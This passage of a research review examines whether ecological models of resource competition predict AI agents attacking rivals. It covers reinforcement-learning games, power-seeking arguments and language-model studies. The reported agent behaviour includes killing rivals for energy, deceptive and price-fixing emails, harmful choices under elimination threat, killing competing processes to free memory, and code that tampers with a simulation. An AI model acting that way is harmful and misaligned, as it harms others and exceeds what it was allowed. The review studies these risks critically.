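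The ordinary learners attacked less, but they also did more of the work, which benefited the agent that had shaped them. They still earned more than they did against agents trained with the earlier methods. Counting only zaps would miss how the two players divided the gains.

More recent work suggests that agents may not need special equations for this. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained sequence models, which use the whole history of an episode to choose the next action. Each agent played 100-round episodes, half against another learner and half against simple opponents with randomly chosen rules. The agent had to work out which kind of opponent it was facing from the opponent's moves.

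These agents learned to cooperate with each other, but they ended up defecting when the researchers either removed the random opponents or told the agents whom they were facing. Weis and colleagues explain that an agent that has to adapt to an unknown opponent during an episode can also be influenced by that opponent. Two such agents try to extort each other, and the mutual pressure leads to cooperation, as in the earlier study.

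The second test is perhaps more interesting for forecasting attacks. The agents that received more information about their opponents cooperated less, because they no longer needed to learn how to read an opponent's behaviour. The training population mattered as much as the type of network. But the repeated prisoner's dilemma has no resource density, and its agents can't aim at or remove opponents. An agent that defects therefore can't prevent its opponent from replying in the next round, as it could in Gathering by removing that opponent.

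*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* applies a related idea to social dilemmas that, like Gathering, play out over many steps. Its agents model their opponent and reciprocate without changes to their rewards. An agent that reciprocates might look peaceful when tested with copies of itself but still attack an unfamiliar, selfish agent.

### Bargaining instead of fighting

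Competitors that understand what each other wants could also make a deal. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a game in which two agents bid for items at the same time. An agent can bid between 0 and 5 for each item. Its reward is its bid times the item's value to it, divided by the larger of 5 and the sum of both bids.

Suppose two agents bid for two items, and each agent values a different item at 5 and the other item at 1. If both agents bid 5 for everything, each gets 3. If each bids 5 for its favourite and 1 for the other item, each gets 4.33. But if one agent bids 5 for both items while the second still bids 5 and 1, the first gets 4.67 and the second gets 2.67, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

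PPO agents learned to bid high for everything. Duque and colleagues' agents started with high bids and then moved towards cooperation, and an opponent that always bid high could not exploit them. Their training rule makes an agent more likely to help its opponent when their past interaction has gone well for the agent, and less likely when it has gone badly.

This kind of deal works because the agents value the items differently. Two agents in Gathering value every apple equally, so they have nothing to trade. They could still divide the map, which would save the time they spend aiming and any apples that fighting wastes. By the calculation above, this would save little when apples are very scarce.

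Duque and colleagues also tried their method in Commons Harvest. Five copies of the trained agent shared the map with two agents that harvested selfishly. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and a selfish baseline agent scores 1, the trained agents averaged 1.63 and PPO agents 0.94. More patches survived for longer. These scores come from the best of ten training runs, and they measure harvest rather than attacks. The patches could have survived because the trained agents ate less, because they drove the selfish pair away, or both.

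### Does almost every goal call for power?

Some researchers argue more generally that any sufficiently capable agent will probably seek resources, survival and freedom of action, whatever its ultimate goal, because these help with most goals. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. Attacking a rival for apples looks like a small example, and if the argument is sound, we should expect such attacks to become more common as agents improve.

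Tarsney (2025) examines the argument with decision theory in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* Tarsney defines an agent's power by the range of outcomes it can bring about, and at what probabilities. If one choice leaves an agent with all the options that another would, plus some more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to make the first choice. If the first choice expands what the agent can do in every direction, the agent is practically certain to make it.

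Most real choices are harder to compare, because each opens some options and closes others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of choices in a way that predicts what an agent with unknown goals will prefer. For example, with four possible outcomes, one choice might let an agent rule out any one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. Another might let it raise the probability of one outcome to one half, with each of the others at one sixth.

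An agent that finds three of the outcomes perfect and one worthless will take the first choice, which guarantees it a perfect outcome, while the second leaves a one-in-six chance of the worthless one. An agent that likes only one outcome will take the second choice, which gives it a one-in-two chance of that outcome instead of one in three. So neither choice gives more power in a sense that fits both agents.

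Attacks on rivals are usually of this harder kind. An agent that shoots in Gathering gives up apples now for the chance of more later, so we need to know k, p, N and the discount factor to predict whether it will shoot. In Wolfpack, removing the partner would also remove the chance of a joint capture, and we could not tell from general reasoning about power whether that loss outweighs the gain.

Tarsney thinks the argument is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome it likes. It is less predictive when there are many comparable agents, because seeking power is then risky and means giving up other things. In the apple games, this suggests paying most attention to an agent that can easily and permanently remove all its rivals. The single armed agent among twelve came closer to that position than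 any agent in a group where all could fire.

Tarsney leaves open when an agent that seeks power will also try to take it from others. An agent can have power without depriving others of it. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza would each accept whatever toppings anyone else suggested, so each has complete power over the order. Tarsney finds it plausible that power becomes at least partly a matter of rivalry when agents want different things and will not defer to each other. For apples, the upper limit of 2m gives a more exact answer. Above it, two agents can both have all they are able to collect, so neither gains by disabling the other.

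Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is more sceptical. Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that many AI systems would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and separates it from the weaker claims that power would help many agents achieve their goals and that many agents would therefore pursue it. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but most would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people, fairness and the law.

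Thorstad also criticises a well-known theorem by Turner and colleagues, which shows that keeping more options open is best for most ways of assigning rewards to states. One objection is that the result depends on how we count states. Suppose a designer added a large network of harmless states that an agent could enter but never leave, where it would only count sheep. If the network were large enough, the same reasoning would imply that most agents tend to go there. If we reply that a sensible agent would treat all those states as nearly the same, we can no longer infer much from the number of states.

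Another objection is that an agent acts on the rewards or values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. Most possible shuffles may favour gaining power, but that is little evidence of what an agent will do unless training could easily have produced them. The same objection applies to attacks on rivals. If we added a thousand empty squares to Gathering behind a one-way door, many imaginable reward functions would favour going through it, but an agent rewarded for apples would stay outside.

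Turner and colleagues also conjectured that when the discount factor is close to 1, so that agents are patient, the best policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad notes that they give little argument for this step, and cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's reply that disempowering others may close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. In Gathering, more patient agents fired more when apples were scarce, which supports the conjecture under scarcity, but patient agents left each other alone when apples were abundant, which counts against it as a general rule.

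Thorstad's objections do much less to rule out ordinary attacks over resources. Removing a rival for 25 steps is far less extreme than disempowering humanity, and it doesn't require an agent to want power in general. The bank robber comparison also helps explain why Gathering agents attack so readily. A person who could profit from a robbery usually has other values that count against it, while these agents are rewarded only for apples.

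## Do language-model agents attack rivals over resources?

The agents in the apple games began with random actions and learned what to do from reward. Agents built on language models already have habits from two stages of training when they enter a simulated world. A company first trains a large neural network to predict human text, and then trains it further to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. At each step of the simulation, a program describes the situation in words, the model writes an action, and the program carries it out.

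In most studies of these agents, the network does not change during the experiment. An agent may have a record of recent steps, because the program includes them in the prompt, the text that the model receives. But a successful attack does not strengthen the tendency to attack, the way it would in a reinforcement learner. The main reason to expect ecological models to apply was that evolution and learning both make successful behaviour more frequent, and that reason does not hold here. If language models attack when attacking is to their advantage, they must either have absorbed a link between shortage and violence from human writing or work out the harms and benefits as they read the prompt.

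These agents usually have no reward function either. A language model given only the rules of a world may try to survive, help its neighbours or dominate them, so we can't calculate whether an attack is worthwhile without guessing the agent's goal.

### Two agents and no food

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested eight models in a world based on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation of simple agents competing for resources. The world was a 30-by-30 grid. An agent used 2 units of energy to move, 1 to stay still, and 150 to produce offspring, and it gained 50 by stepping onto a food source. An agent that ran out of energy died. Agents could also give energy to others nearby or attack them, and an attack killed the victim and gave its energy to the attacker. The prompt included these rules but no instruction to survive.

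For the main test of aggression, the researchers placed two agents next to each other with 20 units each and no food anywhere. If both stay still, both die after about 20 steps. If one kills the other at the start, the killer lives for about 40 steps. The attack transfers about 20 steps of life from one agent to the other without increasing the total, much as an attack in Gathering mostly transfers apples when they are very scarce.

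An agent also gave up almost nothing by attacking. The prompt listed no energy loss for an attack, and an agent could move and attack in the same step. So k is close to zero in the earlier condition for a worthwhile attack, while the removal of the rival is permanent. An agent that maximised only its own survival time should attack at once, before its victim uses up more of the energy.

GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials, and two Gemini models attacked in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked. When the researchers added a sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's rate fell to 16.7 per cent. The last column of the table comes from a separate test with poison.

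| Model | Attacked, standard prompt (%) | Attacked, "game" prompt (%) | Shared energy, standard prompt (%) | Obeyed an order to cross poison (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 16.7 | 0 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 83.3 | 33.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
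| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 83.3 |

The paper does not state the number of trials, but it appears to be six per model and prompt, since every rate is a multiple of one-sixth. Claude Sonnet 4 gave away energy an average of 0.333 times per trial, with a standard deviation of 0.816, which matches six trials in which one contained two gifts and the others none. GPT-4o's 83.3 per cent therefore seems to mean five trials out of six.

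Six trials are too few to estimate attack rates precisely. By a standard calculation, a model that attacked in five of six trials could have a true rate anywhere from about 36 per cent to nearly 100. Zero attacks in six trials do not prove that a model won't attack, since a model that attacked 39 per cent of the time would still produce that result about one time in twenty. The effect of the game sentence is also uncertain. If the sentence made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would still occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time.

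Even so, most models usually refrained from attacking, although an attack used little energy and prolonged the attacker's life. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy instead. In many trials, the two agents searched for food together until both died. A theory that agents only maximise their own energy would have predicted attacks in nearly every trial.

Masumori and Ikegami also ran larger groups for 1,000 steps, with food on the grid and a limit of 60 agents. GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally, while Gemini 2.5 Flash agents tended to attack more when they shared less. So agents attacked even without extreme scarcity. But we can't compare these runs directly with the two-agent test, because the number of agents and their energy changed along with the food.

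### An instinct or a response to the prompt?

Masumori and Ikegami interpret the attacks as a survival instinct that the models absorbed from human text. We can check this against their poison test, in which they told single agents to fetch a treasure and warned them that crossing a poisoned area would soon kill them. Seven of the eight models always obeyed when the path was safe, but four models obeyed in only a third of trials when it was poisoned.

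How a model acts when its own survival is at risk poorly predicts how it will treat a rival in another situation. GPT-4o both attacked and avoided the poison, as expected if a general drive to stay alive caused the attacks. But Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of its trials and walked into the poison every time, while Claude 3.5 Haiku usually refused to enter the poison and never attacked.

The researchers suggest that GPT-4o's lower attack rate in the "game" version means its aggression reflects genuine survival instincts, not strategic play. The opposite reading seems at least as plausible, because the added sentence changed neither the rules nor what the agent stood to lose, so an agent firmly committed to survival should have attacked just as often. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked equally often under both prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking under the game prompt, although the paper's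 text reports that change the wrong way round. The prompt also asked every agent to describe its thoughts and feelings, which may have encouraged some models to write like characters in a survival story. One GPT-style apology, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive," came just before an attack.

In preliminary runs, Masumori and Ikegami replaced "attack and kill" with "attack and eliminate" or just "attack", and the agents behaved similarly.

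Other experiments show more clearly that threatening an agent with removal changes its behaviour. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) told four models that only one of them could win a debate and that a loser would be removed from the platform. Another language model scored their answers for boasting, alarmist language, flattery and personal criticism. On a persuasive-writing task, the average score rose from 0.27 in an ordinary debate to 1.18 under this threat. On factual questions, it rose only from 0.07 to 0.19. Adding a neutral judge that commented on the quality of the answers reduced the persuasive-writing score to 0.71. The agents wrote more hostile answers, but they had no means of disabling each other.

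Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *MemeEconomy*, studied agents that chose internet memes to post and earned points from simulated readers. When an agent had to reach a target to stay in the market, all ten models chose harmful memes more often, by an average of 14.8 percentage points. The memes harmed the people they insulted or lied about, not rival agents, so the result is evidence that pressure to stay in the market leads agents to make more harmful choices, but not that they attack rivals.

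In that study, the higher rate of harmful choices was present from the first round, before an agent could have learned anything from losing. Harmful choices also rose by 9.1 points on average when Sakib and colleagues asked three models to advise a client instead of investing for themselves. The models no longer had a stake of their own, so self-preservation can't be the whole explanation. They may treat a prompt about elimination as a sign that results matter more than restraint.

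A designer can therefore change the rate of harmful behaviour without changing the supply of any resource. A forecast for language-model agents has to account for the wording of their instructions, which has no counterpart in the models of sunbirds or doves.

### More aggression where food was plentiful

*TerraLingua* (2026), a study from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, compared scarce and plentiful food more directly. Each run began with 20 agents on a 50-by-50 grid whose opposite edges were joined. Every agent started with 50 units of energy, lost one per step and lived for at most 100 steps. Agents could reproduce, send messages and leave written notes that outlasted them. All used the same model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, but in most conditions their personality traits, including dominance, varied randomly.

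Agents had no command for killing, but they could take energy from a neighbour, and a victim that lost all its energy died. Taking a few units is therefore theft, and counts as disabling a competitor only if the victim starves or stays away afterwards. Theft brings the thief energy immediately, as a kill does in the Sugarscape test, so neither act is as clear a case of instrumental aggression as firing the beam in Gathering.

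In one exchange, an agent called being11 took 5 units from being14, which took energy back and warned that it would defend itself. Being11 then announced that it was heading north to find food and avoid conflict. The retaliation may have driven being11 away, although neither agent had killed the other.

The researchers used another language model to label the agents' behaviour from their logs. With abundant food, it labelled 0.093 cases of sustained aggression per agent, more than in most other conditions. Its labels for whole communities showed more aggression, punishment and displays of dominance under abundance than in any other condition. Some agents repeatedly took energy from others that entered an area they were defending.

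Most of the ecological models predict the opposite. The scarce food was concentrated in one area, while the abundant food was spread evenly across the grid. Animals should have little reason to fight over plentiful, evenly spread food, and the doves in Barbados were most aggressive over food that was concentrated and predictable.

Agents in the abundant world also received a record of their last 20 steps, whereas those in the standard scarce world saw only the current step, so the fairer comparison is with a scarce condition that had the same 20-step record. The researchers say aggression was also higher under abundance than in this condition, though they show its level only in a graph. Each condition had only five runs, and the populations with abundant food lasted 419 steps on average, compared with 755 in the scarce condition with the 20-step record. The shorter runs gave the agents less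 time to settle into stable arrangements.

More frequent meetings could explain part of the difference, because the aggression score counts cases per agent, not per meeting. Agents in the abundant world interacted with a relatively large share of the population. They also gave energy away more often than agents in most other conditions.

Another possible explanation applies only to agents without a fixed reward. Taking energy uses up an agent's only action for that step, which a hungry agent might need to reach food but a well-fed agent can spare. Under the standard prompt, agents also had no set goal and were free to "explore, survive, cooperate, compete, fight". Once survival is easy, an agent with a dominant personality may turn to other goals on that list. An agent rewarded only for apples would have no reason to do this.

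Individual aggression was highest, at 0.12 cases per agent, in a scarce world where agents could not see each other's notes. Agents there also took energy from each other far more often than in any other condition. In other conditions, agents used notes to share food locations, assign tasks and set rules for sharing. So the ability to keep shared records may have affected aggression at least as much as the food supply did.

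### Misconduct between competing businesses

Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied competition for customers. Each agent ran a vending-machine business for a simulated year, usually against three others at the same location. Each started with $500, paid $2 a day, and had to close its business if it failed to pay for ten days in a row. The agents were told to run their businesses profitably, and could set prices, order stock and email each other.

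The researchers examined 2,583 emails from 20 simulations with 13 models. They classed 12.6 per cent as misconduct, which covered false statements of fact, manipulation, price-fixing and threats. About two-thirds of the misconduct emails contained false statements. Many of these statements may have been mistakes, since the main classifier could check 131 such cases against the recorded reasoning and did not confirm an intention to deceive in any of them.

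Deceptive messages do not disable the competitor that receives them, because it can still sell to the same customers. A lie could contribute to a rival's bankruptcy, but Li and colleagues measured what agents wrote, not how it affected rivals' sales. Price-fixing is even less like an attack, because it benefits the competitor at the customers' expense.

Twelve of the models had also run the same kind of business alone. They earned an average of $3,076 alone and $1,447 against competitors, and nine of the twelve earned less with competitors. This comparison covers profit and how long the businesses lasted. It can't show that competition makes agents behave worse, because an agent on its own has no competitor to mislead. Exploitation competition, here several sellers sharing the same customers, is enough to explain the lower profits.

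In the competitive simulations, agents with little stock were more likely to send emails classed as misconduct. The odds were 1.58 times as high, which would raise a 12 per cent chance to about 18 per cent. The association was weaker when classifiers from two other companies labelled the emails, and with those labels it could have been due to chance. Low stock is also more like hunger than a scarce environment, because the agents competed for customers and the researchers did not vary the number of customers.

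An agent's odds of misbehaving towards a competitor were also 1.65 times as high if that competitor had recently sent it a misleading or otherwise improper email. This was the study's most robust association. It suggests that language-model agents may retaliate without any training in the environment.

### Do more capable models attack more?

Masumori and Ikegami's table does not support their claim that aggression appeared only in larger models, or their warning that it may grow as AI improves. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, though they count both among the larger models when they discuss the poison test. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the lighter version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, attacked as often as Pro under the standard prompt.

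Comparing each larger model with a smaller one from the same company gives a similar result. GPT-4o attacked and GPT-4o-mini did not, which fits the claim. Neither version of GPT-4.1 attacked, nor did either Claude model, and the two Gemini models attacked at the same rate. One pair in four is weak evidence, particularly with six trials per model. These versions date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to the models that have since replaced them.

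Li and colleagues measured capability separately, by how much profit each model made when it ran a business alone. The correlation between a model's rank on this measure and its rate of misconduct was close to zero (−0.07), but with only twelve models, the data are compatible with anything from about −0.6 to 0.5. More capable models were also not noticeably more likely to direct misconduct at less capable ones. However, an email carries little of the risk that makes a chimpanzee wait for a lone victim, so the models may have had less reason to choose weak targets.

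In the meme study, by contrast, Sakib and colleagues found that the threat of elimination raised the share of harmful choices by 8 percentage points in the smallest of three Qwen models, 11 points in the middle one and 26 points in the largest. The larger Mistral and Gemma models also reacted more than the smaller ones, but Gemini 3.1 Pro reacted less than Gemini 3 Flash. Larger models may pick up more of what a prompt implies. If so, size would increase a model's sensitivity to its instructions without making it more aggressive in general.

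Agents trained in the Gathering game fired more when given a larger network, perhaps because the larger network made aiming easier to learn. That explanation does not apply to the Sugarscape test, where any model could attack by naming its victim. Attacking by text command takes no skill, so tests of this kind measure almost only willingness to attack.

### Programs written for Gathering

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote code that controlled ten agents in Gathering itself, where aiming again matters. Two hits removed an agent for 25 steps. The researcher tested each program and returned the code and results to the model, which then wrote an improved version. This was done three times, so these programs, unlike the agents in the other studies, could change in response to the environment.

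Some runs returned only the average number of apples per agent. Others added measures of total harvest, equality, peace and how long apples remained available. In both cases the instruction was to maximise the average reward per agent.

The paper prints examples of the code. One program from the reward-only runs gave each agent a vertical strip of the map and detailed rules for combat. An agent always fired if its shot would remove an opponent, chased wounded opponents up to eight squares away, and fled when one more hit would remove it. A program written with the additional measures assigned each apple site to the nearest agent and never used the beam.

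The combat rules made little sense for the task. The model was supposed to raise the average harvest of ten agents running the same program, so removing a "rival" meant removing a copy whose apples counted just as much. Even a selfish agent would have had little reason to chase anyone. By the earlier condition for groups, an attack that removes one of ten agents for 25 steps must take less than 25/9, or about 2.8, steps to benefit the attacker. A chase across eight squares would normally take longer.

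The model may have written these rules because of how the prompt presented the game. The prompt described the beam as a way to remove rivals and supplied ready-made functions for aiming and for an "exploitative" action. Both models' training data may also have described Gathering and its agents' reputation for shooting each other. In either case, the model based the attack code on how the game had been described, not on a calculation that attacking would be worthwhile.

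The combat rules seem to have done little damage. Gemini's programs collected 4.58 apples per step with reward-only feedback and 4.59 with the additional measures, close to the 4.8 that could grow back. Claude's collected 3.47 and 3.53. Agents with combat rules may rarely have had occasion to use them. The code shows what an agent would do in a fight, but neither the code nor the results table, which gives harvests and equality, shows how often agents fired.

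### Stopping a rival program to free memory

On a shared computer, an agent can free memory or processing time by stopping another program. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a contained test of this behaviour. It shows one run in which Gemini 3 Pro stopped competing processes when memory was short, after instructions that presented fighting over resources as normal. This is observed behaviour and fits the definition of disabling a competitor, but the prompt encouraged it, so the run is not evidence that agents do this unprompted in ordinary use.

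*Beyond Scalar Rewards* contains another requested example, in which a researcher asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find ways of cheating. The model wrote programs that altered the simulation directly. One method set a rival's removal time to infinity, so the agent no longer needed to aim or bear any cost to attack. When an agent can edit the system it competes in, the designer's costs and removal times no longer limit it.

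The ecological variables have counterparts on a shared machine. If each agent has a fixed memory allowance, stopping a rival frees no memory the attacker can use, just as removing a rival gains an agent nothing when apples are very abundant. If the operating system restarts a stopped program within seconds, the removal time is short, so an attack is worth less. These predictions come from the earlier calculations and still need testing with language-model agents.

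### What the experiments varied

The studies changed prompts, models and feedback more often than they changed ecological conditions.

| Study | Resource density | Defendability | Cost of attack and removal time | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masumori and Ikegami, two-agent test | No food in any trial | Not varied | Free attack, permanent removal | Equal energy at the start |
| *TerraLingua* | Scarce or abundant | Changed together with density | Theft uses one action; no set removal time | Random personalities, not differences in fighting ability |
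| Li and colleagues | Number of customers not varied | Not varied | No direct attack | Differences in capability, observed but not controlled |
| *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gathering | Regrowth fixed at 25 steps | Not varied | Removal fixed at 25 steps | All agents ran the same program |

Only *TerraLingua* deliberately compared aggression at different resource densities, and it changed how evenly the food was spread at the same time. None of the studies varied how much an agent gives up to attack, or how long a rival is removed, while holding everything else constant. In some studies the agents differed in personality or general capability, but no experiment made one agent a better fighter than another to see whether it attacked more.

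Researchers could fill several of these gaps with small changes to Masumori and Ikegami's two-agent test, such as adding food at different rates, deducting energy for each attack, or bringing a victim back after a set number of steps. They would need far more than six trials per condition. They would also need to test each condition with several wordings of the prompt, since a single sentence about a game may have changed GPT-4o's attack rate by 67 percentage points.

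## Can models of evolved animals be trusted for agents that learn?

We can state the similarity to natural selection exactly for agents that learn by trial and error, but not for language models with fixed networks. In *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, Börgers and Sarin (1997) proved that a very simple learner changes its behaviour, on average, the same way selection changes a population.

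### One equation for selection and learning

Biologists describe how strategies spread with the replicator equation:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of the population that uses strategy i, fᵢ is the average payoff of that strategy, and f̄ is the average payoff of the whole population. A strategy spreads if its payoff is above average. Its growth also depends on how many animals already use it, so a strategy that no animal uses can't spread, however high its payoff would be.

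The learner in the proof takes each action with some probability, which it updates by Cross learning, a rule from 1973. After an action brings a reward r between 0 and 1, the learner raises that action's probability π by αr(1 − π), where α is the step size. It lowers every other action's probability by αr times that action's current probability. Suppose a learner attacks with probability 0.2 and α is 0.1. If it attacks and gets a reward of 0.5, the probability of attacking rises by 0.04. If it does something else and gets the same reward, the probability of attacking falls by 0.01.

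The average change for action i is the sum of these gains and losses, weighted by how often each action occurs. It equals απᵢ(Eᵢ − Ē), where Eᵢ is the average reward from action i and Ē is the learner's average reward over all its actions. This is the replicator equation with probabilities in place of population shares. When the steps are very small, chance variation averages out and the learner follows the equation closely. Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues (2015) confirmed this in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning* by simulating pairs of Cross learners with a step size of 0.001 in three games, including the prisoner's dilemma.

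We can try the equation on the earlier Hawk-Dove example, with a resource worth 4 and an injury cost of 10. If a fraction x of opponents play hawk, a hawk expects 4 − 7x and a dove expects 2 − 2x, so

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2 − 5x)

When 20 per cent are hawks, a hawk's expected payoff is 2.6 and a dove's is 1.6, so hawks spread. At 60 per cent, the payoffs are −0.2 and 0.8, so hawks decline. The share settles at V/C, or 40 per cent, as before. Cross learning needs payoffs between 0 and 1, so we add 3 and divide by 7. With a step size of 0.01, a learner that plays hawk 20 per cent of the time against similar opponents raises that probability by about 0.0002 per meeting. If its opponents learn in step with it, it also ends up playing hawk 40 per cent of the time.

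The proof covers a single decision that the learner faces repeatedly, with an immediate reward and no changing state, whereas an attack in Gathering brings its reward later, by changing the state. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that the proof also holds only over a fixed, finite stretch of time. Bloembergen and colleagues describe similar equations for Q-learning and for some games with several states, but none covers an agent with a neural network, a partial view of the map and a store of past experience. The proof is therefore a good reason to test ecological models on such agents, but it does not show that the models will hold.

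### The same payoffs can produce different amounts of fighting

Garrido-Merchán works through a Hawk-Dove game in which V/C is one half and concludes that a population of self-interested agents competing for a resource "will settle at this ratio" during training. Whether the population settles there depends on whom the agents train with.

Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024), in *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning*, simulated 200,000 learners that met a new random partner at each step. The population's average behaviour reached the predicted mixture, but most individuals became nearly pure hawks or doves. The researchers argue that each fixed pair would instead end up as one hawk and one dove.

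The equation shows why. Suppose one partner plays hawk 45 per cent of the time and the other 35 per cent, with the payoffs above. The first expects 0.25 more from hawk than from dove, because its partner is relatively peaceful. The second expects 0.25 less from hawk than from dove. The first therefore plays hawk more often and the second less often, until the first always attacks and the second always gives way.

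| Training partners | Outcome when V = 4 and C = 10 | Meetings that become fights | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random partners from a large population | 40% hawks | 16% | 1.2 |
| One policy learning against itself | Plays hawk 40% of the time | 16% | 1.2 |
| The same partner every time | One hawk, one dove | None | 2.0 |

A forecaster who knows exactly how much the resource is worth and how harmful an injury is could still be wrong about how often agents fight. An agent's partners matter less when the game is a prisoner's dilemma, as it usually is in Gathering.

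The learning method matters too. A LOLA agent, which takes its opponent's next learning step into account, played hawk about 70 per cent of the time, more than the equilibrium predicts, when it trained against itself. But a large population of LOLA agents with random partners played hawk at the predicted rate on average.

### An attack has to be discovered

Models of animal conflict usually assume that the best strategy is available, because mutation will eventually produce it. Biologists know this assumption can fail. A strategy can be stable once it is common and still not evolve easily, which is why Hinsch and colleagues started from a peaceful population.

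Learners can permanently lose a good strategy. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020) notes that a Cross learner stops changing once the probability of an action reaches 0 or 1. Suppose one action always brings a reward of 1, another always brings 0.5, and the learner is equally likely to choose either at first. With a step size of 1, as in the original rule, about 29 per cent of learners would never try the better action, because each reward of 0.5 makes the worse one more likely. With a step size of 0.1, fewer than one in 100,000 would never try it.

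Hopkins and Posch (2003), in *Attainability of Boundary Points under Reinforcement Learning*, show that the result also depends on the algorithm. In their example, one action always gives a reward of 2 and the other always gives 1. Players using one well-known learning rule can settle on the worse action, while players using another never do, even though both rules lead to nearly the same replicator equation.

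A designer can prevent a learner from giving up an action by making it explore throughout training, as the agents in Gathering did. But an agent usually learns little from a single exploratory shot, because one hit does not remove the rival.

*Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (2011) studies agents that choose better actions more often but not always, and finds that where their learning settles also depends on how much they explore. This exploration distorts the Hawk-Dove model's forecast most where attacks should be rare. Suppose that when one action is worth 1 unit more than the other, agents choose it about 2.7 times as often. In the example above, they would play hawk 44 per cent of the time instead of 40. If the injury cost were 40, they would play hawk about 18 per cent of the time instead of the predicted 10, and fights would be about three times as common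 as predicted.

Agents take longer to learn complex behaviour. In *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), agents needed up to four days of training before they reliably exchanged resources. The environment also made this easier, because they spent about half of their training steps in a three-by-three area with four others. Agents may therefore stay peaceful in training only because they had too little time or too few close encounters to learn to attack.

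### Agents that learn quickly or at different speeds

Evolution and learning can behave differently even when both lead to the replicator equation in the limit of small steps. In *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics*, Falniowski and Mertikopoulos compared them in a class of two-action games where an action becomes less rewarding as more players choose it, as playing hawk does. In their biological model, the population always reached equilibrium, however long the time between generations. A standard learning rule reached equilibrium only when the steps were small, and with larger steps it cycled or, in most of these games, eventually became chaotic.

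In the Hawk-Dove example, that learning rule becomes unstable at a step size of about 1.7. With a step size of 2, the share of hawks would go from 45 per cent to 33, then 50, then 27, because all the agents react at once to the same shortage or excess of hawks.

Reward curves may not reveal such cycles. Garrido-Merchán simulates the replicator equation for rock-paper-scissors, where the average reward stays at zero while the shares of the three strategies keep rising and falling in turn. Researchers therefore need to record the attack rate separately throughout training.

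The agents may also learn at different speeds. In *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) placed 448 agents that produced a resource and 192 that only consumed it on a ring of 64 patches. The agents learned where to move, and crowding lowered their payoffs. When both types learned at the same rate, their total payoff was about 10 per cent lower than if they had moved at random. When the consumers learned at a quarter of that rate, the total was 27 per cent lower, and the agents travelled around the ring in bands.

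The resource and the number of agents were the same in both cases, so an ecological forecast based only on those would have missed the difference. Timing also mattered in the commons game, where the first agent to guard a rich region gained a lasting advantage. Animal populations also have histories, but a designer can change the order and speed of learning with a single setting.

### Reward is not fitness, and removal is not death

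Injury lowers an animal's fitness even if a biologist's model omits it, but it lowers an agent's reward only if the designer's reward function or the rules of the game make it do so. Leaving out a penalty can remove a whole part of the ecological prediction. In Gathering, for example, the lower threshold disappeared because attacking had no fixed penalty.

Designers can also penalise agents for harming others, which natural selection does not normally do when the animals are unrelated. When Zhang and Zhao penalised each agent for the crowding it imposed on others, the agents recovered much of the lost payoff.

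An animal that dies in a fight has no more offspring, but an agent that loses a fight usually returns in the next episode with the same network, having missed only the reward it could have collected in the meantime. How much it risks by fighting therefore depends on the time left in the episode. Suppose an agent collects 0.1 apples per step and has a discount factor of 0.99, so that early in a long episode its future reward is worth 10 apples. If it has an even chance of winning a fight for 5 apples, and the loser is out for the rest of the episode, it should give way until about 69 steps remain and fight after that. It can follow this rule only if it can tell how much time is left, and agents in Gathering could not see a clock.

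Deaths can also restrain fighting in an animal population. In the model by Kokko and colleagues, fights killed so many animals without territories that the survivors did better to wait for a vacancy than fight. Training lacks this restraint if the number of agents resets every episode.

An evolutionarily stable strategy resists rare invaders, but agents that train only among peaceful partners get no practice in resisting anyone. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* describes a test that places one aggressive agent among eight residents that hold territories. It predicts that residents that can still defend themselves will do much better than residents that share the territory equally well but have forgotten how to defend themselves. Peace during training is therefore weak evidence that a population would stay peaceful if an attacker arrived.

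### Direct comparisons with ecological predictions

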